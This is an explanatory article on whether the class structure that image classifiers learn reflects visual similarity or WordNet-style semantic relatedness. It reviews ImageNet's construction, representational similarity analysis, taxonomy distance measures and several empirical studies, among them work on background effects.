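# Visual similarity and semantic relatedness as competing explanations of the class structure that image classifiers learn

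## What does it mean to say that looks and meaning are confounded in image classes?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a class name, such as "toy poodle" or "traffic light", from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units that each compute a number from the outputs of earlier layers. Engineers train the network on labelled photographs instead of writing rules for recognising each class. They adjust the connections between units a little at a time until the network returns the right name more often.

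A trained network treats some classes as close together and others as far apart. This pattern, its class structure, usually looks sensible to people, with dog breeds near other dog breeds and animals far from machines. Dogs belong to the same kind and also look alike, so a network that had learned only what things look like might produce much the same arrangement as one that had learned what kinds of things there are.

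### ImageNet and the taxonomy behind it

Much of the research on class structure uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose classes come from WordNet. WordNet is a database of English begun at Princeton University in 1985. It groups words with the same meaning into sets called synsets, each of which stands for one concept. The bird and the machine called "crane" have separate synsets, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that they are also separate classes in ImageNet. WordNet links synsets in several ways. The "is a" links (a whippet is a dog, a dog is an animal) arrange the nouns into a taxonomy, with superordinate categories such as animal or vehicle above narrower ones.

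The best-known part of ImageNet is the set of 1,000 classes used in an annual competition. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another, which is why there are 120 dog breeds but no class "dog". For each class, the builders queried search engines with WordNet's synonyms, sometimes adding the word for a parent category ("whippet dog"), and then paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained the object. This produced about 1.2 million training images. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still uses the same 1,000 classes, and follows WordNet's links upwards to label every image with broader concepts such as plant or tool.

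Ordinary training does not use WordNet's links between classes. The target for each photograph is a one-hot label, a list of 1,000 numbers with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If a network gives "toy poodle" a probability of 0.6 for a picture of one, the penalty is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to "miniature poodle" or to "snail". Huang, Zhen and Liu (2021), in *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition*, stress that neither the task nor the feedback contains information about how the classes relate to one another. So the network cannot simply have copied the taxonomy from its labels, although WordNet did influence the data. Its categories set the boundaries between classes, and some of the image searches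 included its parent words. What the network learned from the pictures remains an open question.

### From activations to a table of distances

When a network processes a photograph, each unit in a layer takes a value, and the list of these values is the layer's representation of the photograph. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes a brain's representation as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Similarly, a layer of 1,000 units gives each photograph a position in a 1,000-dimensional space, and photographs that excite the units in similar ways lie close together.

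To compare classes rather than single photographs, researchers average a network's activations over the images in each class. Huang and colleagues did this with AlexNet, a network from 2012, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. They then correlated the average patterns for each pair of classes. At the last layer, toy poodle and miniature poodle correlated at 0.99, snail and fur coat at −0.62, and the average pair at 0.21. Subtracting each correlation from 1 gives a distance, which is 0.01 for the poodles and 1.62 for the snail and fur coat. A table of all these distances, called a dissimilarity matrix, describes the class structure numerically. For 1,000 classes, it covers 499,500 different pairs. Averaging hides unusual photographs, and if the images in a class form two clusters, their average falls between the clusters, where there are no images.

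Representational similarity analysis compares a matrix of this sort with another that covers the same classes. A network can therefore be compared with a taxonomy, even though the units of one can't be matched directly to the nodes of the other. In Kriegeskorte and Kievit's description, the researcher obtains a pattern for each item, computes a matrix of the dissimilarities between every pair, and correlates its entries with the corresponding entries of the other matrix. The correlation often uses ranks, so that only the order of the distances counts. To test whether a correlation could be due to chance, the researcher shuffles the item labels many times and checks how often a shuffled matrix correlates at least as strongly. The other matrix may come from WordNet, people's judgements, a brain scan or a second network.

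A high correlation means only that two systems space the items alike. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a test on small networks, each trained to output two features of varying difficulty. Two networks that both computed a hard feature, whether a sum was odd or even, scored as less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple features. Distances can thus mostly reflect the property that dominates the activations, and barely reflect another property that the network also computes.

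### Meaning and looks, defined

Two classes can be close in meaning because they are semantically related or because they are semantically similar. Semantic relatedness covers any link in meaning, including use, place and association. Semantic similarity is the part of relatedness that concerns only what kind of thing something is, and it is measured along "is a" links. Cars and gasoline are more closely related than cars and bicycles, but cars and bicycles are more similar (Resnik, 2011, *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*). *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) gives tea and cup as a pair that is highly related but not similar, since one is a drink and the other a vessel, and warns that authors sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. Huang and colleagues have "relatedness" in their title, but their WordNet measure follows only "is a" links, so they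 measure semantic similarity. The distinction matters in practice for photographs because tea usually sits in a cup, and a network could learn similar representations for two such classes merely because they appear in the same pictures.

"WordNet distance" can refer to any of several measures. The simplest counts the links on the shortest path between two classes. Resnik objected that links differ greatly in span. For example, "rabbit ears" is one link from "television antenna", and "phytoplankton" is one link from "living thing". He proposed scoring two concepts by the information content of their most informative shared ancestor. The information content of a concept *c* is −log *p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the probability of encountering an instance of *c* in text. Nickel and dime share the ancestor "coin", while nickel and credit card share only the broader "medium of exchange", so they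 score lower. On 28 pairs of nouns, this measure correlated at 0.79 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.66 for counting links and 0.90 for a new group of human raters. Huang and colleagues used a third measure, Wu and Palmer's 2*N*/(*N*₁ + *N*₂), where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the depths of the two classes below the root and *N* is the depth of their nearest common ancestor. Two classes at depth 3 score 4/6, or 0.67, if they share an ancestor at depth 2, and 0 if they share only the root.

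Visual similarity, or how alike the images of two classes look, is harder to define, and the term is of little use without specifying the level at which the images are compared.

Comparing images at the level of pixels and textures means comparing their raw pixel values or the statistics of their surfaces, such as fur or painted metal. Pixel comparison is brittle. Brust and Denzler (2018) note in *Not just a matter of semantics* that shifting an image by a single pixel significantly changes its distance to other images, and even puts it at a nonzero distance from the original.

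Outline shape is an object's form, such as long and thin or round and squat, regardless of its surface. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) measured it in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* by asking people to arrange images by perceived shape.

Parts and complex features, such as an eye, a tail or a wheel, are a level above outline. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016), in *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, compared a model built from such features with one built from category labels such as "mammal". Having eyes, fur and a tail is closely tied to being a mammal, and most of the difficulty in separating looks from meaning comes from links like this. Showing that a class structure does not follow outline does not rule out that it follows parts.

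Looks and meaning are also not cleanly separate in the measures used for each. *SimLex-999* (2014), a set of human similarity ratings for pairs of words, introduces car and bike as semantically similar because of their common physical features. Resnik remarks that nickels and dimes are both small, round and metallic, and that the taxonomy captures this implicitly by placing both under "coin". Measures of meaning therefore already include some information about appearance. Brust and Denzler caution that features learned by a network may disregard real visual differences, because training optimised them for telling categories apart. A measure of looks taken from a trained classifier may therefore contain some of the category information that it should exclude.

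### Four classes and a toy dog

Dogs and wolves share fur, four legs and a muzzle, and both are canines. Cars and trucks share wheels and windscreens, and both are motor vehicles. One hypothetical network could group these four classes purely by looks, and another purely by kind, where kind means only animal or artefact. For each network, a pair of classes scores 0 if both fall in the same group and 1 if they don't.

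| Pair | Grouping by looks | Grouping by kind |
|---|---|---|
| dog – wolf | 0 | 0 |
| car – truck | 0 | 0 |
| dog or wolf – car or truck (four pairs) | 1 | 1 |
| toy dog – dog or wolf (two pairs) | 0 | 1 |
| toy dog – car or truck (two pairs) | 1 | 0 |

On the original four classes (the first three rows), the two matrices are identical, with a correlation of exactly 1. No statistic computed from them can distinguish the two networks, and more photographs of the same four classes would not help. Two variables are confounded when they vary together in this way, so that an effect of one can be mistaken for an effect of the other. Zeman and colleagues point out that shape and category go together in natural images, so a network that seems to sort by category may be sorting by shape. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, describe the same problem for human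 vision, where animate and inanimate things also differ in shape, curvature and texture. The pairing is not peculiar to one dataset, because form tends to follow function.

*Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes an experiment in which Long and colleagues distorted pictures of animals and objects until people could no longer recognise them, keeping only local texture and coarse form. The distorted pictures still evoked the same large-scale layout of animate and inanimate in human visual cortex as the originals, so appearance alone was enough to evoke it.

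Adding a toy dog to the set helps separate the two explanations. It looks like the dog and the wolf, but it is an artefact, like the car and the truck. The set now has ten pairs, and the correlation between the two predictions drops from 1 to 0.17. Adding a wolf-shaped mug as well lowers it to −0.07, so the predictions are almost uncorrelated. Objects that resemble members of a category they do not belong to are called look-alikes. A set of images chosen so that looks and kind predict different groupings is called a dissociating design.

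Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) tested two such predictions in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*. Their 99 test images showed 33 animals, 33 ordinary objects and 33 objects shaped like animals, such as soft toys and a butterfly-shaped rattle. One predicted matrix grouped the animal-shaped objects with the animals, and the other grouped them with the ordinary objects. They correlated each predicted matrix with the matrix of a real network.

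Researchers can also hold looks nearly constant and change what kind of thing an image shows. Boger and Firestone generated images that people see as a dog in one orientation and as a boot when rotated. Participants found a target roughly a tenth of a second faster when the other items differed from it in animacy than when they matched it. Human vision therefore registers something beyond low-level features. However, the experiment did not test networks, and Boger and Firestone concede that the difference between natural and man-made things would explain the result as well as animacy does.

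Real classes are less clear-cut than the four in the table. Brust and Denzler give the example of orchids and sunflowers, which are both flowers but don't look much alike. Across many classes, visual and semantic similarity are imperfectly correlated, so statistical methods can try to separate their effects even on ordinary photographs. The two explanations are also compatible. A network may use both kinds of similarity, in proportions that change from layer to layer, so it makes sense to ask how much of the class structure each one explains.

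### Errors and unfamiliar objects

The distinction matters because the two networks may behave differently in use. Kriegeskorte and Kievit observe that items which cluster in a representation are easy for a later stage to group together, so the arrangement provides a basis for generalisation. If a network's animal classes form a compact cluster based on looks, a wolf-shaped mug will land inside it, and a program that uses the cluster to count wildlife will also count decoys. If the cluster is based on kind, the mug will stay with the other mugs. Similarly, a network that goes by appearance should place a leaf insect among leaves, while one that goes by kind should place it among insects. Their ordinary mistakes should differ too, with the first confusing the orchid with whatever resembles it and the second confusing it with the sunflower. These predictions don't depend on how one defines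 "conceptual".

Mismatches between looks and meaning matter most for classes with few or no training images. Brust and Denzler mention industrial and medical applications and wildlife monitoring as fields where labelled images are scarce, and they discuss methods that use WordNet to infer what an unseen class is like from related classes. Such methods can work well only where semantically related classes tend to look alike. Where related classes look different, the inferences are misleading, and Brust and Denzler's results suggest that wrong semantic information is much worse than none.

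## How closely do visual and semantic similarity go together, and why?

On average, classes that are closer together in WordNet look more alike, but there are many exceptions. The strength of the correlation depends on how researchers measure visual similarity, and part of it comes from the settings where people photograph objects rather than from the objects themselves.

### Fifteen thousand categories

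Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, tested the link on an early release of ImageNet with 9.4 million images in 14,791 categories. This release included superordinate categories such as "vertebrate", each of which contained all the images of the categories beneath it. For semantic distance they chose a formula by Jiang and Conrath:

*D*(*S*, *T*) = 2 log *p*(*A*) − log *p*(*S*) − log *p*(*T*)

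Here *p*(*S*) is the share of all images that belong to category *S*, and *A* is the narrowest category that contains both *S* and *T*. Suppose *S* and *T* each hold 1/32 of the images and *A* holds 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 2 × (−3) + 5 + 5 = 4. If the only category that contains both is the root of the taxonomy, which holds every image, then log *p*(*A*) is 0 and the distance rises to 10. In ImageNet, the distance between carnivore and primate was 3.87, and the distance between carnivore and fish, which share only the broad ancestor "vertebrate", was 9.04. The formula uses Resnik's information content, with images counted in place of words, but it also accounts for how specific the two categories are. Two narrow categories can therefore be far apart even under a fairly narrow ancestor, if each holds only a small share of that ancestor's images.

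For visual distance, Deselaers and Ferrari relied mainly on GIST, a hand-designed summary of an image. GIST divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid and records how strongly edges run in each direction within each cell, at three scales and in three colour channels, which gives 960 numbers. These numbers roughly describe the layout of a scene and the coarse texture of its regions, but not parts such as eyes or wheels. GIST isn't trained on labels, so it can't pick up category information the way a classifier's features can. Deselaers and Ferrari defined the visual distance between two categories as the average distance from the mean GIST description of one to the GIST description of each image in the other. They left out pairs in which one category contained the other, since those share images.

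On whole photographs, visual distance rose steadily with semantic distance. Colour histograms and a method that counts small recurring patches gave similar curves. Deselaers and Ferrari then repeated the GIST comparison on cropped objects, using boxes that mark the object in about 142,000 of the images. Below a semantic distance of 10, the curve for cropped objects climbed much faster than the curve for whole photographs. It grew less steep between 10 and 20 and flattened above 20, whereas the curve for whole photographs became steeper at the far end.

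They attribute the difference to backgrounds. Dogs and horses often appear in similar surroundings, so whole photographs of them resemble each other more than the animals do. Photographs of animals and man-made objects differ even more than their subjects do, because the surroundings are radically different. If this is right, the GIST similarity of the objects themselves stops tracking semantic similarity once two categories are far enough apart, and only the backgrounds continue to track it. A network that separates animals sharply from machines could be using those backgrounds. However, only 548 synsets had bounding boxes, so part of the difference between the curves may come from which categories were included.

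Deselaers and Ferrari sorted the pairs of categories into 100 bins by semantic distance and plotted the mean visual distance in each bin. They gave no correlation coefficient. The trend in these curves is clear, but bin averages can rise smoothly even when individual pairs scatter widely around them, so the curves don't show how well the semantic distance between two particular categories predicts how different they look.

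Narrower categories were also more uniform in appearance. The average squared distance of a category's images from their mean fell from 0.25 at the third level of the taxonomy, where categories are as broad as "transport", to 0.20 at the twelfth. For cropped objects it fell further, from 0.27 to 0.18. Pérez-Arnal, Vilalta and colleagues (2018), in *A Visual Distance for WordNet*, noticed a similar pattern inside a trained network, where images of more specific classes more often shared the same unusually strong activations.

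A practical test in the 2011 paper gives some idea of how much the taxonomy adds to appearance. The task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same everyday category, such as "car", when the system had never been tuned on that category. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, comparing the photographs directly by GIST scored 67.4. Deselaers and Ferrari then looked up the 400 ImageNet pictures most similar to each photograph and compared the categories those pictures came from, which raised the score to 74.7. When they instead added up the Jiang-Conrath distances between those categories, a measure of how far apart they lie in WordNet, the score was 63.8, lower than for appearance alone.

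### A hundred classes and ten measures

Brust and Denzler quantified the link between visual and semantic similarity on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They used five measures of each kind so that the result would not depend on a single definition. All five semantic measures follow WordNet's "is a" links. The table shows their values for a toy taxonomy in which dogs and wolves are canines, cats are felines, canines and felines are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and mammals are animals.

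| Measure | Calculation | Dog – wolf | Dog – cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length (distance) | Links on the shortest path | 2 | 4 |
| Depth-bounded path (similarity) | 2 × greatest depth of the taxonomy − links from each class up to their nearest common ancestor | 6 | 4 |
| Ancestor overlap (similarity) | Shared ancestors ÷ all ancestors of either class | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Ancestor mismatch (distance) | log₂(1 + unshared ancestors ÷ all ancestors of either class) | 0.42 | 0.65 |
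| Jiang-Conrath (distance) | *I*(*x*) + *I*(*y*) − 2*I*(*A*) | 0.46 | 1.13 |

The ancestor measures count each class as one of its own ancestors. In the last row, *I* is information content, which Brust and Denzler computed from the taxonomy alone, without word or image counts. Their formula is *I*(*x*) = *k*(1 − *d*/*n*) + (1 − *k*) log(depth of *x*)/log(greatest depth), where *d* is the number of classes below *x*, *n* is the number in the whole taxonomy, and *k* is ½ in the table. A class scores high if it lies deep in the tree and has few classes below it. To make the measures comparable, they turned each distance *D* into a similarity, 1/(1 + *D*), so a path of two links becomes 0.33 and a path of four links becomes 0.2.

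All five WordNet measures place the dog nearer to the wolf than to the cat. Across the classes of CIFAR-100, their average rank correlation with one another was 0.89, so the choice among them makes fairly little difference to the ranking. This agreement can't show that WordNet itself orders the classes well, because the measures are all based on its taxonomy.

The choice of visual measure matters a great deal. Brust and Denzler used five. Two compared raw pixels, one by squared and one by absolute differences. The third was the structural similarity index, which is designed to take account of human vision, and the fourth was the distance between GIST descriptions. For these four, they compared every test image of one class with every test image of the other and took the average. The fifth was the rate at which five trained ResNet-32 classifiers mistook one class for the other. The average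 agreement among the five measures was only 0.17. Two classes may match in overall brightness but differ in layout, or differ in both and still share parts that lead a network to confuse them.

Brust and Denzler rescaled the five visual and five semantic measures to a common range and averaged each set. The two averages correlated at 0.23. When they shuffled the class names before computing semantic similarity, the correlation disappeared. A baseline that uses no taxonomy, scoring 1 for identical classes and 0 for different ones, correlated with visual similarity at 0.17. When they used only the classifiers' confusions to measure visual similarity, the correlations were higher, at 0.39 with semantic similarity and 0.21 with the baseline.

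The small gap between 0.23 and 0.17 is misleading because the calculation included pairs that match a class with itself, which make up 100 of the 10,000 ordered pairs. The baseline equals 1 for those pairs and 0 for the rest. Such a measure can reach a rank correlation of at most √(3 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 0.17, with any measure that has no ties. The baseline reached that maximum, which happens only if pairs of identical classes fill the top of the visual ranking, as they should. They fill the top of the semantic ranking by definition. Removing them from both rankings would lower the 0.23 to roughly 0.2, so most of the correlation comes from pairs of different classes. The correlation is still weak, and the semantic ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the visual ranking.

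The 0.23 correlation also depends on what goes into the visual measure. One fifth of the measure consists of confusions made by networks trained on CIFAR-100's own labels. These confusions correlate with WordNet better than the combined measure does, so they probably raise the 0.23 somewhat, while the brittle pixel comparisons probably lower it.

Brust and Denzler attribute the higher correlation for confusions, 0.39, to the networks' capacity for abstraction, which they liken to the repeated abstraction that produces a taxonomy. But a trained network can also detect eyes, fur and wheels, which a pixel comparison can't, and related classes tend to share such parts. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether confusions follow WordNet more closely because the network has learned something about kinds or because it captures complex visual similarity better than a pixel comparison does.

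Brust and Denzler found that the three pairs of classes with the strongest disagreement between visual and semantic similarity all included "forest". The other class in each pair was an animal that people tend to photograph among trees, so the pictures look alike even though WordNet places the two concepts far apart. Orchids and sunflowers show the opposite pattern, since both are flowers but they don't look alike. Brust and Denzler suspect that the forest cases arise from reducing a whole picture to one noun. "Deer" and "forest" are far apart in WordNet because they are semantically related but not semantically similar, yet full descriptions of the two photographs would both mention trees.

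### A later figure, from network features and word use

In *Unpacking similarity effects in visual memory search*, Shang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) measured visual and semantic similarity separately for an experiment on human memory. They collected 1,020 pictures from 60 categories, half animate and half inanimate. For visual similarity, they correlated the activations that pairs of pictures produced in each layer of AlexNet. For semantic similarity, they used word2vec, which gives words similar representations when they occur in similar contexts in a large body of text. Across the 1,770 pairs of categories, the two measures correlated at 0.07 in AlexNet's first layer and 0.43 in its sixth.

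The figure of 0.43 is nearly twice the one from CIFAR-100, but the two measure different things. Word2vec captures all kinds of relatedness, not only how alike two kinds of thing are, and AlexNet's later layers had been trained on labelled classes. The rise from the first layer to the sixth fits the general pattern that the link between visual and semantic similarity appears stronger with more complex visual features. The rise could reflect higher-level similarities in appearance or category information learned in training.

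Even at the sixth layer, there were large mismatches between visual and semantic similarity. The most visually similar pair of categories in AlexNet was fish and bow tie, with a correlation of 0.61. Frog and rabbit, both animals and fairly close in word2vec at 0.40, had a visual correlation of only 0.07. Shang and colleagues then asked 64 people to memorise some of the objects and to reject others they had not seen. Visual similarity, semantic similarity and membership of the same broad category each explained part of the variation in reaction times that the others did not.

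### Why related classes tend to look alike

Among animals, visual and semantic similarity go together mainly because of common descent. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) illustrates its dataset with a branch that runs from mammal through placental, carnivore, canine, dog and working dog to husky. Most of these steps follow zoological classification, which groups animals by ancestry, and animals with a recent common ancestor usually inherit similar bodies. A husky and a wolf, for example, inherited their similar muzzles, coats and gaits from shared ancestors. WordNet distance between animals therefore roughly tracks how long ago their lineages split, and so how much time their bodies have had to diverge. There are exceptions even within this branch, where "working dog" groups breeds by what people use them for.

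How closely two animals are related does not always predict how similar they look. Bats and whales are both placental mammals, but they have adapted to such different lives that they share almost no visible features. Distantly related animals may also evolve similar features because they face similar demands, which biologists call convergent evolution. Echidnas, which lay eggs, and porcupines, which are rodents, evolved their coats of sharp spines separately. Both are among ImageNet's 1,000 competition classes. Killer whales and great white sharks both have streamlined bodies with a tall fin on the back, though killer whales are mammals and sharks are fish. In mimicry, one species evolves to resemble another because the resemblance itself helps it survive or reproduce. Hoverflies are harmless, but they have the yellow and black bands of wasps, which deter predators.

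Artefacts have no ancestry of this kind, and WordNet arranges them largely by function. Deng and colleagues' second example runs from vehicle through craft, watercraft, sailing vessel and sailboat to trimaran. The resemblance here comes from physics, since anything that must float and catch the wind needs a hull and a sail, and anything that rolls along a road needs wheels. Members of a category look more alike when their function constrains their shape more tightly.

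Objects with the same function can look very different. An hourglass, a sundial and a digital clock all tell the time, but one uses sand, another a shadow and the third a lit display. Deselaers and Ferrari saw this problem when they chose a prototype for each category, the image closest to the category's average. They scored each prototype by the average squared distance from it to the category's images, so a low score means a good fit. The best included rift valley (0.13) and Atlantic manta (0.15). The worst included grate (0.82), serape (0.71) and Venetian blind (0.71), which they describe as man-made objects defined by function, with large visual variability. The grate category covers very different objects, and serapes, a kind of garment, come in many colours and appear both alone and on people.

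The scores may also depend on repeated edges and on the settings of the pictures. Grates, Venetian blinds and striped cloth all produce strong repeated edges, which GIST records, so small changes in their position or angle produce large distances. The good prototypes depend a lot on their settings. The rift valley pictures are mostly sky and grass, and the mantas are large dark shapes under water.

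The way people form categories is another cause. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose 1970s work both ImageNet papers cite, argued that certain visible properties tend to occur together, and that everyday categories tend to follow these groupings. Creatures with feathers, for example, usually also have wings and beaks. People most readily name things at what she called the basic level, such as "bird", rather than the narrower "sparrow" or the broader "vertebrate". Deselaers and Ferrari summarise her theory as saying that people agree on a typical bird, with a typical shape and feathers, but not on a typical animal. Deselaers and Ferrari's image prototypes fit this reasonably well. The prototypes for "cat" and "bus" represented their categories, while the one for the whole of ImageNet was an even grey texture.

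Some of the correlation between visual and semantic similarity may exist because people defined many categories by shared appearance. A learner of English can pick up the concept "bird" largely by sight. The correlation is weaker where scientists have grouped things against their appearance, as when zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish, and where a category exists for legal, commercial or practical reasons.

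The way ImageNet was built may also make the correlation stronger there than it would be for a random sample of nouns. Its builders kept pictures that paid workers could recognise as showing the class, which favours concepts with a recognisable look. Deng and colleagues mention "two-year-old horse" as a class that is by definition hard to illustrate, and report that for some synsets the workers reached no majority on any image.

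The parent-category words in the image searches may have had a similar effect. Deng and colleagues added such a word only when it also appeared in WordNet's definition of the class. The definition of a whippet contains both "dog" and "greyhound", so they searched for "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet dog". They did this to get more pictures, because each search engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand per query. Russakovsky and colleagues used the same procedure to collect extra images for the 1,000-class competition, and drew the validation and test sets from those images.

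According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), such seemingly innocuous details of the collection process significantly affect the resulting dataset. In this case, a search for "whippet dog" might favour pictures that are typical of dogs in general, on a lead or on a lawn, and so make the photographs of different breeds more alike. The workers who checked the results could reject a picture of the wrong breed but had no reason to reject a typical pose. The size of any such effect is hard to judge. ImageNet's builders also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, which would have worked against the effect by making the pictures more varied.

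### Shared backgrounds as a third explanation

Two classes may be close in a network's class structure because their objects appear in similar settings, rather than because the objects look alike or are of the same kind. Killer whales and sharks both appear against blue water, and dogs and horses both appear on grass. A network trained on whole photographs can use the water or the grass as evidence of the class, and classes that share a setting will then share part of their representation. A shared setting is both a form of semantic relatedness and a visual property of the photographs, so it makes the two explanations harder to distinguish unless a study controls for it.

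In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used a dataset called ImageNet-OOC1k to measure how much backgrounds contribute to classification. They erased the main object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used an image-editing network to fill the gap with plausible scenery, and tested 35 classifiers on the results, ranging from ResNets to vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Six representative models still identified the class of the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Placing the objects on plain or noisy backgrounds instead lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photographs. The networks therefore rely mainly on the object but also use its surroundings.

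The wrong answers to the empty scenes were close to the missing object's class more often than expected by chance. Bersch and colleagues measured the distance between classes using the last layer of ten trained classifiers. That layer holds a list of weights for each class, and a class scores highly when an image's activations match its weights. They compared the directions of these lists for every pair of classes and averaged the results over the ten networks. By this measure, hens are near other birds, and coral reefs are near sea creatures. Of the wrong answers to empty scenes, 25.5% were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class, compared with an expected 2.9% when the object labels were shuffled across the backgrounds. Answers outside this group sometimes named what the picture did show, such as "seashore" for a coast or "valley" for mountains.

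A classifier can therefore lean towards birds when shown a farmyard with no bird in it, so shared settings probably account for some of the class structure. The result can't show how much of the neighbourhood is semantic, though, because Bersch and colleagues defined nearby classes by the classifiers' own weights, not by WordNet. The filled-in scenes may also contain traces of the editing.

In their main experiment, they pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of the backgrounds, producing 953,862 composite pictures, and tested how recognition depends on the distance between the pasted object's class and the class that the scene originally contained. When they measured distance using classifier weights, accuracy fell steadily as distance grew, by 14.5 percentage points on average over the 35 models. An appendix repeats the analysis with the same pictures and answers but other definitions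 of distance.

| Source of the distance between classes | Accuracy from the nearest to the farthest classes |
|---|---|
| Weights of ten classifiers | Falls by 14.5 points |
| Classifier layers added to three networks trained without labels | Falls by 12.0 points |
| Resemblance between the classes' images, by closest match | Falls, then rises to 2.2 points above the start |
| CLIP's representations of the class names | Falls, then rises above the start |
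| Path length in WordNet | Falls, then rises |

For the second row, Bersch and colleagues froze three networks trained on images alone and trained a single new layer on each to tell ImageNet's classes apart. For the third, they used one of these frozen networks, DINOv2, without the added layer and compared the images of different classes directly. The fourth row uses only the text side of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, with phrases such as "a photo of a hen". CLIP's accuracy as a classifier still declined overall as this text-based distance increased, but as WordNet path length increased, it fell and rose like that of the other models.

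A steady decline thus appeared only when the distance came from a layer trained to distinguish the classes. Bersch and colleagues conclude that such layers capture the directions that matter for choosing between classes, while the other measures describe other relations between the classes. Eight of the ten classifiers that supplied the distance were also among the 35 tested, but this overlap probably explains little of the decline, which was 13.3 points for the 21 models from unrelated families and 15.4 points for those eight.

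The curve for WordNet may be partly due to the uneven span of its links, since two classes in a finely divided branch can be many links apart but close in every other respect. Bersch and colleagues tested only path length, so a measure based on information content could behave differently.

A higher correlation between two dissimilarity matrices does not necessarily mean that they lead to similar predictions about a network's errors. The distances from direct image resemblance correlated with those from the ten classifiers at 0.43, while the distances from the layer added to DINOv2 correlated with the classifiers' distances at only 0.24. Yet only the distances from the added layer reproduced the decline in accuracy.

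For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance instead of falling. Nature scenes interfered most with objects that didn't belong in them, while scenes with roads, rooms or furniture more often did no harm. Bersch and colleagues hypothesize that this is because almost anything can plausibly turn up in a room. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate semantic from visual mismatch between an object and the scene around it.

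The influence of shared settings seems to persist even when the pictures don't show the setting. Aminoff, Baror and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior*, used pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, in 73 pairs that belong to a common context, such as bicycle and helmet, easel and palette, or hairdryer and barber's chair. People rated these pairs 5.02 on a six-point scale of relatedness, and rated reshuffled pairs, such as hairdryer and bird, 1.88.

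Aminoff and colleagues then compared how VGG16, a 2014 network trained on ImageNet, represents the objects. After setting aside two extreme pairs, they found that objects from the same context were more similar than unrelated objects in every layer they studied above the first. In the last hidden layer, related objects were on average twice as similar as unrelated ones (a ratio of 2.01), and different pictures of the same kind of object were three times as similar (3.05). The related pairs were no more alike than the unrelated ones in their pixels or local edge directions. Related objects such as a bicycle and a helmet don't look alike at those levels and aren't the same kind of thing, so the network most likely represents them similarly because they appeared together in the training photographs.

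Over all pairs, VGG16's similarities correlated with people's responses at about 0.8, but mostly because of the large difference between the related and the reshuffled pairs. Among the related pairs alone, the correlation was between 0.20 and 0.23 in three experiments and was significant in only one. Reshuffling can also pair an artefact with an animal, such as a hairdryer with a bird, whereas many of the related pairs consist of two artefacts. Some of the related pairs' extra similarity could therefore reflect a shared superordinate category, or parts and materials that artefacts have in common and that pixel and edge measures don't capture. Training a network on objects without their backgrounds would test more directly what the settings contribute.

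## What does agreement between a network's classes and WordNet show?

Image classifiers trained only to name objects learn a class structure that partly matches WordNet. The match recurs across architectures, appears within the first epoch of training, and mostly survives when researchers remove the backgrounds. The training labels contain no taxonomy, which implies that the structure came from the images. The match alone does not show whether the networks group classes by semantic relatedness or by visual similarity.

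### AlexNet's classes against WordNet

Huang and colleagues used AlexNet to address a dispute over whether people's semantic concepts form through abstract symbols that don't depend on perception or grow out of perception. The two views are hard to test in children, who see things and hear about them at the same time. An ordinary classifier is trained on images without information about how their classes relate.

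The comparison uses Wu and Palmer's measure of WordNet similarity for every pair of the 1,000 classes. The measure divides twice the depth of the two classes' nearest common ancestor by the sum of the classes' own depths. A golden retriever is 17 links below the root and a garbage truck is 11. Their nearest common ancestor, "whole", is 3 links down, so the pair scores 6/28, or 0.21. Golden retrievers and Labrador retrievers share the ancestor "retriever", 16 links down, and score 32/34, or 0.94.

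The table gives the correlations between these scores and the similarities inside AlexNet. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Part of AlexNet's class structure | Correlation with WordNet |
|---|---|
| Last layer, all 1,000 classes | 0.56 |
| Last layer, living things only | 0.70 |
| Last layer, artefacts only | 0.41 |
| First and second layers | 0.21 and 0.15 |
| Third, fourth and fifth layers | 0.41, 0.51 and 0.53 |
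| Retrained copy, after one epoch | 0.60 |
| Retrained copy, 19 broad groups, after one epoch | 0.65 |
| Retrained copy, classes within those groups, after 40 epochs | 0.38 on average |

A correlation of 0.56 means that WordNet accounts for about 31% of the variation in AlexNet's similarities. The correlation also holds within living things and within artefacts, so it doesn't come only from the split between them. It is considerably stronger among living things, as one would expect if it depends on appearance, because common descent makes things look alike more than shared function does. The difference could also arise because WordNet's artefact branch is less orderly, which would make any measure fit it less well. ImageNet's 120 dog breeds probably also strengthen the correlation among living things, because they supply 7,140 of the 82,621 pairs, and these pairs are close in WordNet and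 mostly similar in build.

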